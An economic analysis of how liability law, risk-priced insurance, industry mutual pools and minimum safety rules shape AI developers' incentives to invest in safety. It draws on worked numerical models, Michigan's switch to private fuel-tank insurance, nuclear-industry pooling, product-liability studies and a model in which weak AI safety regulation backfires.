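Suppose an accident would cost $20 billion, and the developer would owe all of it in damages and could afford to pay. As in the earlier example, the risk without safety effort is 10% and k is 1, but a unit of effort now costs $40 million, and a new technique halves that cost. An uninsured developer would reduce the risk to 0.2% at the old price and 0.1% at the new one.

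If an insurer covers the whole loss and charges a fixed premium because it can't observe the developer's care, the developer's marginal share of the loss is zero. The developer then makes no safety effort at either price, so the risk stays at 10%.

An insurer that understood this would charge at least $2 billion. The developer would refuse, because going uninsured would cost it only about $0.2 billion in safety effort and expected damages. So the danger arises mainly when an insurer misjudges the risk or doesn't realise its policy covers it. Insurers also protect themselves by leaving part of the loss with the customer. If the developer had to pay the first $2 billion, its marginal share would be 10%, and the new technique would lower the risk from 2% to 1%.

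### A premium that follows care

A developer with only $2 billion to lose also has a 10% share without insurance. Suppose the law requires it to insure the full $20 billion, and the insurer observes its safety effort and charges exactly the expected payout. Lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point now saves the developer $20 million in premiums, even though it could not have paid $20 billion in damages. Its marginal share is 100%, so it lowers the risk to 0.2% and pays a premium of $40 million.

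When the price of safety halves, lowering the risk to 0.1% costs another $14 million and saves $20 million in premiums, so the developer does it. The developer would have less reason to hurry if the insurer adjusted the premium only once a year.

| Developer and its insurance | Marginal share | Risk when the price of safety halves |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay $20bn, uninsured | 100% | 0.2% → 0.1% |
| Can pay $20bn, full cover, fixed premium | 0% | 10% → 10% |
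| Can pay $20bn, pays the first $2bn, fixed premium | 10% | 2% → 1% |
| Has $2bn, uninsured | 10% | 2% → 1% |
| Has $2bn, full cover, premium follows care | 100% | 0.2% → 0.1% |
| Has $2bn, plus $5bn of cover, premium follows care | 35% | 0.6% → 0.3% |

Actual premiums reflect a developer's care imperfectly. If the premium fell by only 5 cents for each dollar of expected payout prevented, full cover would give the developer with $2 billion a marginal share of 5%. At the old price of safety, the developer would leave a risk of 4%, twice as high as without insurance. If the premium fell by 30 cents, the risk would be 0.7%. Insurance makes this developer safer as long as the premium falls by more than 10 cents per dollar prevented. A developer that could pay all the damages already has a share of 100%, so imperfectly priced insurance lowers it.

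Insurers can also require particular precautions. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of cyber insurers requiring multi-factor authentication, a second check when someone logs in. As with a fixed standard of care under negligence, once a developer meets the insurer's requirements, cheaper safety lowers the risk it poses only if the insurer asks for more.

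### Fuel tanks in Michigan

In 1988, the US government began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks, most of them filling stations, to show that they could pay to clean up leaks. Many were small businesses, and a bad leak could cost more than all the profit a station would ever make. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) finds that insurance can produce efficient care where fines after an accident don't, because small firms escape the fines through bankruptcy.

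Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to provide the cover. Owners typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whatever its condition, and fuel taxes paid for most of the rest. Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's change.

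One large private insurer charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Over 30 years, a double-walled tank saved more than $5,300 in premiums at present value and cost only $2,600 to $3,000 more than a single-walled one. If the extra cost had once been $7,000, a fall to $3,000 would have persuaded a privately insured owner to buy the safer tank. An owner in a state fund would have saved nothing on fees at either price.

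| State | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from mid-1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because new federal rules required better tanks. But they fell by 1.53 more per 100 facilities in Michigan than in Illinois. Yin and colleagues calculate that Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, saving about $400 million in cleanup costs.

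That estimate assumes Michigan's rate would otherwise have fallen by the same amount as Illinois's. Michigan started with more leaks, so it may have had more room to improve. If its rate had instead fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50, and private insurance would have prevented about 2,000 leaks. The effect is still large, though the evidence comes from one state's change of policy.

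Private insurance might also have led owners to hide leaks, since a reported leak raised the premium by 10–20%. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely because inspectors checked the ground whenever an owner removed a tank, and failing to report a suspected leak could cost $11,000 a day.

Stations closed at about the same rate in Michigan as in Illinois, so the closure rate alone doesn't explain the difference. Either the stations that closed in Michigan were more prone to leaks, or those that stayed open took more care. Both are plausible responses to risk-based premiums. Michigan's owners had cover before and after the change, so the study measures the effect of pricing that cover by risk, not whether insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones.

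### When insurers reduce harm

Trout gathers examples from many industries of insurers that reduced accidents and insurers that didn't. Insurers tend to do better with a few large business customers, because thorough inspections are then worth the expense. The prospect of a huge payout also helps, since the insurer can't risk waiting for claims before working out the right price. Mutual insurers, which their customers own, have the strongest record. Their members gain directly from fewer accidents and know a lot about one another's business.

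Competition between insurers can work against safety. If one insurer pays for research that makes its customers safer, a rival can offer those customers a lower premium without having paid for the research. An insurer with a monopoly keeps more of the benefit.

Insurers can also reduce payouts without reducing harm. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who kept damaging evidence about a breach hidden. Trout argues that strict liability makes this less tempting, because hiding carelessness no longer protects the customer from liability. Under negligence, a monopoly insurer might lose money by supporting safety research if the research raised the standard that courts expected all its customers to meet.

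Trout then asks whether insurance could make the leading AI developers safer. A single company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay that much in damages themselves. Trout thought in 2025 that Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, might not be able to, but it probably could at its November 2026 value of $1.75 trillion. Insurance can therefore do little to raise the largest developers' share of the costs of accidents that cost about $20 billion.

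The case for insuring developers rests on other problems. Developers are racing one another, they underfund safety research that would help everyone, and Trout thinks many founders are overconfident. In the one-developer model, a developer that believes the risk is a tenth of its true level behaves like one that bears 10% of the catastrophe costs. With a $20 billion accident and safety at the old price, it leaves a risk of 2% instead of 0.2%. A premium based on the insurer's more accurate estimate would correct the mistake.

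Trout recommends requiring only the few most advanced developers to insure, and only against specified catastrophes, with cover of about $2 billion or more each. Insurance bought under a broad requirement to carry about $100 million would mostly pay for small accidents that existing policies already cover. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6–10% of the coverage limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, and that little cover would probably be available much beyond $500 million. Trout therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If the developers refused, governments could make insurance companies pool their money and offer the cover together.

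The requirement would also rule out pure captives, which are insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent company. When a developer pays a premium to its own captive, the money and the risk stay with the same owners, so the developer's marginal share doesn't change. No one outside the company checks its estimate of the risk, either.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and would presumably benefit from more demand for it, though the company did not fund the article.

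### AI insurance in 2026

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) described a market that was only beginning to price AI. As of March, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from "silent cover", meaning policies that don't mention AI, such as general liability and cyber insurance. If the insurer never asks how safe a customer's AI is, the price can't reflect it, so for these losses the marginal share is close to zero. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at the Lloyd's of London insurance market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

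Insurers have started to exclude AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard clause that removes generative AI from general liability policies, and several large insurers have written their own exclusions. Under an exclusion, a company that can pay bears its full share of the loss again, but when a company can't pay, the victims bear the loss.

Catastrophes from advanced AI are largely uninsured because existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. A few specialist insurers now sell policies written for AI that cover failures such as invented answers and leaked data. Their limits go up to $50 million, which is 0.25% of the cost of a $20 billion accident. The largest technology companies already insure some of their risks through captives, which are insurers they own. Trout and colleagues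 think cover worth billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards.

### How nuclear operators came to inspect one another

In the 1950s, American electricity companies were unwilling to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance, limited their liability and promised government help above the limit. Today, insurance companies pay roughly the first $500 million of harm to the public. All the country's operators then contribute up to about $13 billion in total, no matter which one had the accident, and the government deals with anything beyond that. In a $100 billion accident, the whole industry would bear about 13% of the cost.

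Suppose five AI developers formed a similar pool. An accident at any of them would cost $13 billion, and each would pay a fifth, or $2.6 billion. If one developer lowered its risk of an accident by a percentage point, it would save an expected $26 million, and its four rivals would together save $104 million. The rivals would have good reason to inspect it and press it to improve.

The pool could increase the risk, however, if each developer was wealthy enough to pay the $13 billion alone. In the pool, each would have a marginal share of 20% and, with safety effort at $40 million a unit, would leave a risk of 1.5%, compared with 0.3% if it had to pay the full amount itself. To get back to 0.3%, the pool would have to inspect its members and charge each one for the risk it created.

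Congress added the shared payments in 1975, but operators did not start policing one another until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Each operator presumably preferred to leave the policing to others, and a payment due only after an accident was easy to ignore. Trout takes this as a sign that making AI developers share the bill after a catastrophe may not be enough.

After the Three Mile Island accident damaged the whole nuclear industry's reputation, operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and spread good practice. They also formed a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which mainly covers damage to their own plants. Operators must belong to the institute to buy this insurance, and the inspection results affect their premiums, so a careless operator pays more even before an accident.

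The institute relies mostly on peer pressure, but it once forced out two senior executives at a plant's owner by leaking damaging information to the government regulator. The leak worked because the regulator could revoke the plant's licence, so it is hard to tell how much of the industry's improvement came from insurance and how much from the threat of public regulation.

Trout and colleagues propose a similar tower of cover for AI catastrophes. Private insurers would provide the first layer and governments the last. In between, developers could insure one another through a mutual, and if the responsible developer went bankrupt, the rest of the industry could pay some of the remaining damages. Catastrophe bonds could add money from investors, who would lose it if a specified disaster happened. But these bonds are expensive because investors must put up the full amount in advance, and the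 bonds make up only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

A developer's incentives would differ between the layers. A mutual that inspected its members and priced their risks could make each member's marginal share nearly 100% in the layer the mutual covered. In a layer where developers split unpaid damages equally, each would bear only a fraction of the harm it caused. In the government's layer, the developer's marginal share would be zero unless the government charged for the cover.

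### Pricing a catastrophe that hasn't happened

Yin and colleagues studied tens of thousands of sites where leaks were common. Insurers have no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and even records of smaller AI failures quickly go out of date. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own is doubling about every four months. They suggest that insurers rely more on technical tests and attempts to break a system's safeguards, repeated as the system changes.

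The nuclear insurers had few accidents to learn from either. According to a 1981 study cited by Trout, their premiums implied about one serious reactor accident for every 400 years of operation. The government's best-known estimate was one for every 20,000 years. A 1992 analysis of actual events found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

Insurers have done much worse with dangers they hadn't thought about. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover. An unexpected kind of AI catastrophe could surprise insurers in the same way.

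Trout accepts that insurers may be unable to tell which AI developers are more careful, but thinks they could still base premiums on easily observed things, such as how widely a developer deploys its systems. In the simple model of care, this would leave the marginal share near zero, because more safety effort wouldn't lower the premium. But such pricing could help when a developer would otherwise use cheaper safety to build or deploy more powerful systems, since expansion would raise its premium.

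### When every claim arrives at once

An insurer with 1,000 policies of $10 million each, and a 1% annual chance of a claim on each, expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than $200 million in a year. If all the customers depend on the same AI model, and that model has a 1% annual chance of failing everywhere at once, the average annual payout is the same, but the insurer owes $10 billion in a year when the model fails.

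Three companies supply more than 80% of the AI models that businesses use. Trout and colleagues advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses caused by a fault in the underlying model. Businesses would then have to bear these losses or recover them from the model's developer, and any recovery would increase the developer's share. But insurers and courts would need detailed records to tell whether the model was at fault or the business had set it up badly.

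A mutual for leading developers would have the opposite problem, with too few members to spread the risk. If five developers each bought $2 billion of cover at an annual premium of 8%, the mutual would collect $800 million a year. It would take two and a half years of premiums to cover one full claim, and twelve and a half to cover all five. Until then, the mutual would need outside capital or a promise from its members to pay in more.

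### Small limits beside large harms

Even $20 billion of insurance would cover only 0.13% of the cost of a $15 trillion catastrophe. If such a catastrophe had a 1% chance, the expected harm would be $150 billion, but a perfectly accurate premium for the cover would be $200 million. The premium alone would barely change the incentives of a developer with $1.75 trillion to lose.

Badly priced insurance wouldn't make this developer less careful about such a catastrophe either. Even if the premium didn't depend at all on how careful the developer was, it would still lose everything it owned to the unpaid damages, so its share of the $15 trillion would stay at about 11.7%.

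Trout expects the larger benefit to come from what an insurer does to protect its own money. An insurer with $2 billion at risk might pay for safety research or insist on precautions that also reduced the chance of much worse catastrophes. This depends on large and small disasters having similar causes. Weil's proposal for punitive damages after near-misses depends on the same assumption.

Governments could go further by insuring harm that private insurers can't cover and charging developers according to the risk. This premium would work like Pigou's tax on externalities. In the example, it would be nearly $150 billion, and halving the risk would save the developer about $75 billion. The government would first need a credible estimate of the risk. Trout says methods such as prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, need considerable work before they could produce one.

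A government could instead promise to cover the excess for free. The American terrorism insurance programme gives insurers such a subsidy, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

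## Does liability make safety research more valuable or less?

Liability and well-priced insurance raise a developer's share of catastrophe costs, while safety research makes reducing the risk cheaper. If a developer already does some safety work, making it bear more of the cost leaves less of the harm it ignores for cheaper techniques to remove. A developer that does no safety work may respond only when both changes happen.

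### When liability and research replace each other

In the one-developer model with an exponential curve, the developer leaves a risk of c/(αkD). Doubling its share, α, therefore lowers the risk as much as halving the price of safety, c. In the worked example, a catastrophe costs $1,000 billion and safety effort costs $2 billion a unit. A developer with a share of 0.1 leaves a risk of 2%, and either change cuts it to 1%.

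Halving the price of safety and doubling the developer's share of catastrophe costs both lead the developer to make 2.3 units of effort, but that effort costs $2.3 billion at the halved price and $4.6 billion at the old one. Halving the price is therefore worth $10.9 billion to society and doubling the share is worth $8.6 billion, before counting the cost of the research or the courts. The developer gains $1.9 billion from cheaper safety and loses $1.4 billion from the larger share, so it has a selfish reason to welcome safety research and lobby against liability.

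The table gives society's gain from halving the price, from a larger increase in the share, and from both together.

| Change in share | Halve the price only | Raise the share only | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 → 1 | $10.9bn | $13.4bn | $17.6bn |
| 0.005 → 0.02 | $0 | $0 | $49.3bn |

In the first row, the separate gains from liability and research add up to $24.3 billion, but doing both yields only $17.6 billion. Once the developer bears all the harm, halving the price of safety adds $4.2 billion instead of $10.9 billion. Liability and research are partial substitutes here because both remove some of the same harm that the developer had been ignoring.

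In the second row, a larger share and a lower price reduce the risk only in combination. A developer with a share of 0.005 buys no safety effort at either price. Raising its share to 0.02 makes the first bit of effort worth $2 billion a unit to it, which only matches the old price, so it still buys none. If the price also falls to $1 billion a unit, the developer buys safety effort and the risk falls from 10% to 5%.

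Even here, a large enough change works on its own. Raising the developer's share of catastrophe costs from 0.005 to 0.1, with safety at its old price, would gain society $76.8 billion. But a modest liability law and a modest safety technique could each look like a failure if people judged them separately.

Liability law may change while the research is under way, so the funders of a ten-year programme should consider what share of catastrophe costs developers will bear when it ends.

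### Who would pay for the research?

The same halving of the price is worth very different amounts to the developer and to society.

| Developer's share (α) | Developer gains | Society gains | Developer's part of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.2bn | $4.2bn | 100% |
| 0.1 | $1.9bn | $10.9bn | 18% |
| 0.02 | $0.3bn | $49.3bn | 0.6% |

If the research cost $3 billion, a developer with a full share of the harm would pay for it, so government or charity funding would mostly save that developer money. Developers with shares of 0.1 and 0.02 would refuse, although society would get back more than three times the cost in the first case and sixteen times in the second. At $6 billion, the research wouldn't be worth funding for the developer with a full share, but society would still get back more than the cost if it were done for either of the others. Outside funding therefore does the most good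 when it pays for techniques for developers that bear little of the harm, provided they bear enough to use them.

Selling the technique would tend not to get it to the developers where it would do the most good. Suppose an independent laboratory invents it and offers a licence to three developers, one at each share in the table. If the laboratory must charge them all the same fee, it earns most by charging just under $4.2 billion and selling only to the developer with a full share. Society then gains $4.2 billion out of a possible $64.4 billion. If the laboratory could charge each developer a different fee, it would sell to all three but still collect only a tenth of what society gained.

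Free publication lets all three use the method, but that may not be enough if adopting it takes work. If each developer had to spend $500 million adapting it, the one with a share of 0.02 wouldn't adopt it, and society would forgo $48.8 billion. A grant of $200 million would persuade that developer to adopt it. Paying for ready-made tools and for engineers to install them could therefore be as valuable as paying for the original research.

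None of this affects the developer that bears a 0.005 share of catastrophe costs. Even if the method were free, that developer would still have to pay $1 billion for each unit of safety effort, so somebody would have to subsidise the effort, raise the developer's share or require the precautions by law. If developers can use better safety to build more powerful systems, publishing the method can do harm as well as good.

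### Does liability reward invention?

Making developers bear the full cost of catastrophes they cause doesn't guarantee enough safety research if other developers can use the results. Suppose five developers who bear the full cost could each save $4.2 billion from a technique that costs $10 billion to invent. Together they would save $21 billion, but none would pay for it alone.

*It's All in the Mix!* (Endres, Friehe and Rundshagen, 2014) models two polluting firms. Each firm chooses how much research to do and then how much to pollute, and part of its research also improves the other's technology. Under strict liability, each firm pollutes the right amount for the technology it has, but does too little research because it ignores what the other firm gains. Adding a subsidy equal to that gain corrects the research and produces the best outcome for society.

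The firm that does research more cheaply should get the larger subsidy, since its discoveries help a firm with worse technology. To set the subsidies this way, the government must know each firm's research costs. If it doesn't, and must treat both firms alike, the only liability rule Endres and colleagues consider that can still produce the best outcome is a version of negligence that sets a standard for technology as well as for pollution.

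In the model, firms pay for all the damage they cause, which probably overstates what AI developers would pay. If firms paid a smaller share, the same subsidy would leave them polluting too much.

Ordinary negligence can reduce the reward for invention if courts raise the standard of care in response to new techniques. In the worked example, a developer that meets the standard saves $3.9 billion from halving the price of safety if the standard stays the same, but only $3.2 billion if courts raise it to suit the new price. If switching to the new technique costs $3.5 billion, the developer will switch only if it expects the standard to stay the same, even though switching would benefit society in either case.

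Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni (2014) studied this sort of choice between old and new technology. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that they examined how the incentive to adopt depends on the standard of care, such as whether courts apply one standard to every technology or favour the new technology. In the numerical example, leniency towards adopters would be worthwhile, because the harm from an outdated standard is smaller than the savings from the technique.

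Strict liability avoids the problem because the developer was already paying for the remaining harm, so it collects the whole $4.2 billion gain. It also gives the developer reason to look for the right kind of technique. Suppose a $500 million fix would eliminate the $2 billion of expected harm that remains after a developer meets the negligence standard. A developer would buy the fix under strict liability, but under negligence it owes nothing for that harm, so it would prefer a technique that made the required precautions a little cheaper. Endres and Friehe, in *Led on the Wrong Track?*, show that polluters choose the socially best kind of technical change under strict liability but may choose an inferior one under negligence.

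A firm with a safer method must also decide whether to share it. *Incentives to diffuse advanced abatement technology under environmental liability law* (Endres and Friehe, 2011) finds that if the method makes every further cut in pollution cheaper, polluters have the right incentive to share it under strict liability and too little under negligence. Negligence may do better if the method makes small cuts cheaper but deep cuts more expensive.

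*Environmental Liability Law and Induced Technical Change* (Endres, Rundshagen and Bertram, 2008) finds that when research spills over to other firms, the spillovers distort innovation less under negligence than under strict liability, provided courts set the standard of care close enough to the best achievable level. That condition is hard to meet for AI because the technology changes every few months.

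### Does liability produce safer designs or fewer products?

Critics of American product liability have long argued that it makes companies afraid to innovate. A simple model in Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, shows why the effect could go either way. A company chooses its chance, x, of successfully developing a new technology, and research costs it x²/2. Its best choice is

x = (extra profit) + (reduction in the chance of injury) × H,

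where H is what an injury would cost the company. A higher H encourages technologies safer than the existing one and discourages riskier ones.

Suppose a new design would add 0.1 to profit and cut the chance of injury from 30% to 10%. If the company's liability for an injury, H, doubles from 0.5 to 1, the company spends more on researching the design, which raises the research's chance of success from 20% to 30%. If the design would instead add 0.3 to profit but raise the chance of injury from 10% to 30%, the same increase in liability leads the company to spend less, and the chance of success falls from 20% to 10%. Total research spending can therefore rise or fall, and we can infer little about safety from it without knowing what the company is researching.

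*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared liability costs with research spending at large American manufacturers between 1980 and 1984. At the sample's average level, liability costs raised research intensity by 15%. The effect came more from research on products than from research on production processes, which fits the idea that companies were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits. Very high liability costs lowered research intensity.

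The direction of cause between liability and research is uncertain. *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (Viscusi, 2012) notes that industries with rapid technological change have high liability costs. Viscusi suspects that courts are hostile to novelty, in which case research might attract liability as well as respond to it. He also cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd in which American states that limited liability had about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths over two decades. That result is hard to reconcile with the simple view that more liability means safer products.

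Liability can also create customers for inventors who aren't liable. *Punishing Robots* reports an earlier study by the same two economists, which covered 1985 to 2005 and looked at states that capped some of the damages doctors could owe. The caps were associated with a 15% fall in patents for medical devices. The fall was largest in fields where patients sued most often, probably because the caps left doctors there with less reason to buy equipment that helped them avoid mistakes. But the caps did not seem to affect the most valuable patents.

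The clearest case of liability deterring products comes from medical implants. In the late 1980s, surgeons found that jaw implants made by Vitek were breaking up inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of raw material for each implant and received a few thousand dollars in total revenue from them. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

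DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Silicone breast implants had set off similar lawsuits, and several other large suppliers also left the market. In a survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to serve implant makers, mainly because they feared being sued.

Galasso and Luo used American patents from 1985 to 1995 to compare implants with other medical devices, leaving out the jaw and breast implants that had led to the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. Implant patenting also fell at American companies relative to foreign ones, which had easier access to foreign materials. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers didn't fall noticeably, since implants were a tiny part of their business.

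The lost devices cost an estimated $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting any benefit from fewer failed implants. In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

DuPont's legal costs were enormous compared with its sales, but taking more care would hardly have reduced them, so its marginal share was close to zero. The only way to avoid the costs was to leave the market. Galasso and Luo think AI could have the same problem, because large suppliers serve many small companies that would go bankrupt if sued. A developer that had to defend itself against every misuse of its model by medical start-ups might stop selling to them.

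When patients sue the maker of a product directly, the damage to innovation seems to be smaller and temporary. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a mass lawsuit over a device, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device in the same category. These lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. Other companies in the category also slowed down, but by less. The decline did not spread to other categories and ended soon after the litigation did.

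Patenting did not slow down in the meantime. Devices that companies introduced during or after the lawsuits were also safer than earlier ones, judging by reports of deaths and injuries and by the text of patents. Liability delayed products, but it also seems to have pushed research towards safety, roughly as the simple model predicts.

All of these studies concern injuries that are common enough to produce lawsuits and that mostly happen to the people using the product. They support the view that bearing a moderate share of the cost of harm encourages a company to do safety research when care reduces its costs. They can't show how a developer would respond to liability for a catastrophe that has never happened and might bankrupt it.

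### What cheaper safety does under a minimum standard

Governments can also require a minimum level of safety, whatever the developer's share. If that minimum is higher than a developer would choose, cheaper safety may make compliance cheaper without increasing safety, as with a fixed negligence standard. The table shows the effect of halving the price of safety for a developer with a share of 0.1, assuming perfect enforcement.

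| Rule | Risk | Society gains | Developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% → 1% | $10.9bn | $1.9bn |
| At least 2 units of effort | 1.35% → 1% | $5.2bn | $2.1bn |
| At least 3.9 units | 0.2% → 0.2% | $3.9bn | $3.9bn |
| 3.9 units, rising to 4.6 | 0.2% → 0.1% | $4.2bn | $3.3bn |

Once the price of safety halves, the developer chooses 2.3 units anyway, so a two-unit minimum no longer has any effect. A 3.9-unit minimum still requires more safety than the developer would choose, so it buys the same 3.9 units as before and the whole gain is money saved.

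A strict rule lowers the social value of the technique but makes the developer willing to pay more for it. With a share of 0.02 and no rule, the developer would pay at most $0.3 billion to halve the price of safety. Under the 3.9-unit rule, it would pay up to $3.9 billion. The rule creates demand for cheaper compliance, but not for research that would reduce risk below the legal limit. As under negligence, a developer gains slightly less from inventing if it expects the government to tighten the rule.

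The effect of a new safety technique depends on whether the rule specifies the work or the result. Suppose the technique makes each unit of effort twice as effective. If the rule requires 3.9 units, the developer still does them all, and the risk falls from 0.2% to 0.004%. If the rule requires a risk of 0.2%, the developer does half as much work and the risk doesn't change. In this example, the second rule is better for society because it saves the developer $3.9 billion, while the first reduces expected harm by only $2 billion. With a catastrophe ten times as large, the first rule would be better because it would reduce expected harm by almost $20 billion.

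*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that share the revenue from one product. One builds a general-purpose AI system, and the other adapts it for a specialist use, such as in hospitals. Both can improve the product's safety and performance. In this model, a weak safety rule that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than having no rule.

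In the basic example, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, the two companies split revenue equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5. The general-purpose developer receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, leaving a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the government requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.4, below its current 0.5. The general-purpose developer can now add no safety, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. It spends nothing and gets half of 0.4, or 0.2, which is more than the 0.1875 it got before. Total safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

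In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a higher one raises safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with this type of cost, some weak rule backfires whenever both companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. This can still happen if the companies negotiate how to split revenue before they invest. A rule that applies only to the general-purpose developer never backfires.

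Safety rules that apply to both companies can make both more money. If the general-purpose developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, each company adds 0.5 and earns 0.25 from safety instead of 0.1875. Neither would do this voluntarily, because each pays the full cost of its own effort and gets only half the revenue. Under the rules, each can count on the other to add its 0.5.

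Tsoy finds no such backfiring in a model with competing specialists. In that model, a minimum safety standard below the level the market already provides has no effect. A higher one never reduces either side's investment, although a very strict one might lead companies not to use AI. Tsoy attributes the disagreement with Laufer and colleagues to their model's simpler costs and its lack of competition and detailed bargaining. The timing of the bargaining probably matters too. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after choosing how safe to make its AI, so it is paid less if it leaves more of the safety work to its customers. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on how to split revenue before choosing how much to invest in safety, which makes it profitable to leave the work to someone else.

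If the revenue split comes first, cheaper safety can turn a useful rule into a harmful one. Suppose the rule requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.8. At the original cost, the rule raises total safety from 0.5 to 0.8. If the cost of safety then halves for both companies, they would reach 1 without any rule. Under the rule, however, the general-purpose developer does better by adding nothing and letting the specialist bring the product up to the required level, so total safety stays at 0.8. For cheaper safety to raise total safety, the government would have to raise the minimum as the cost fell, or apply a rule to the general-purpose developer as well.
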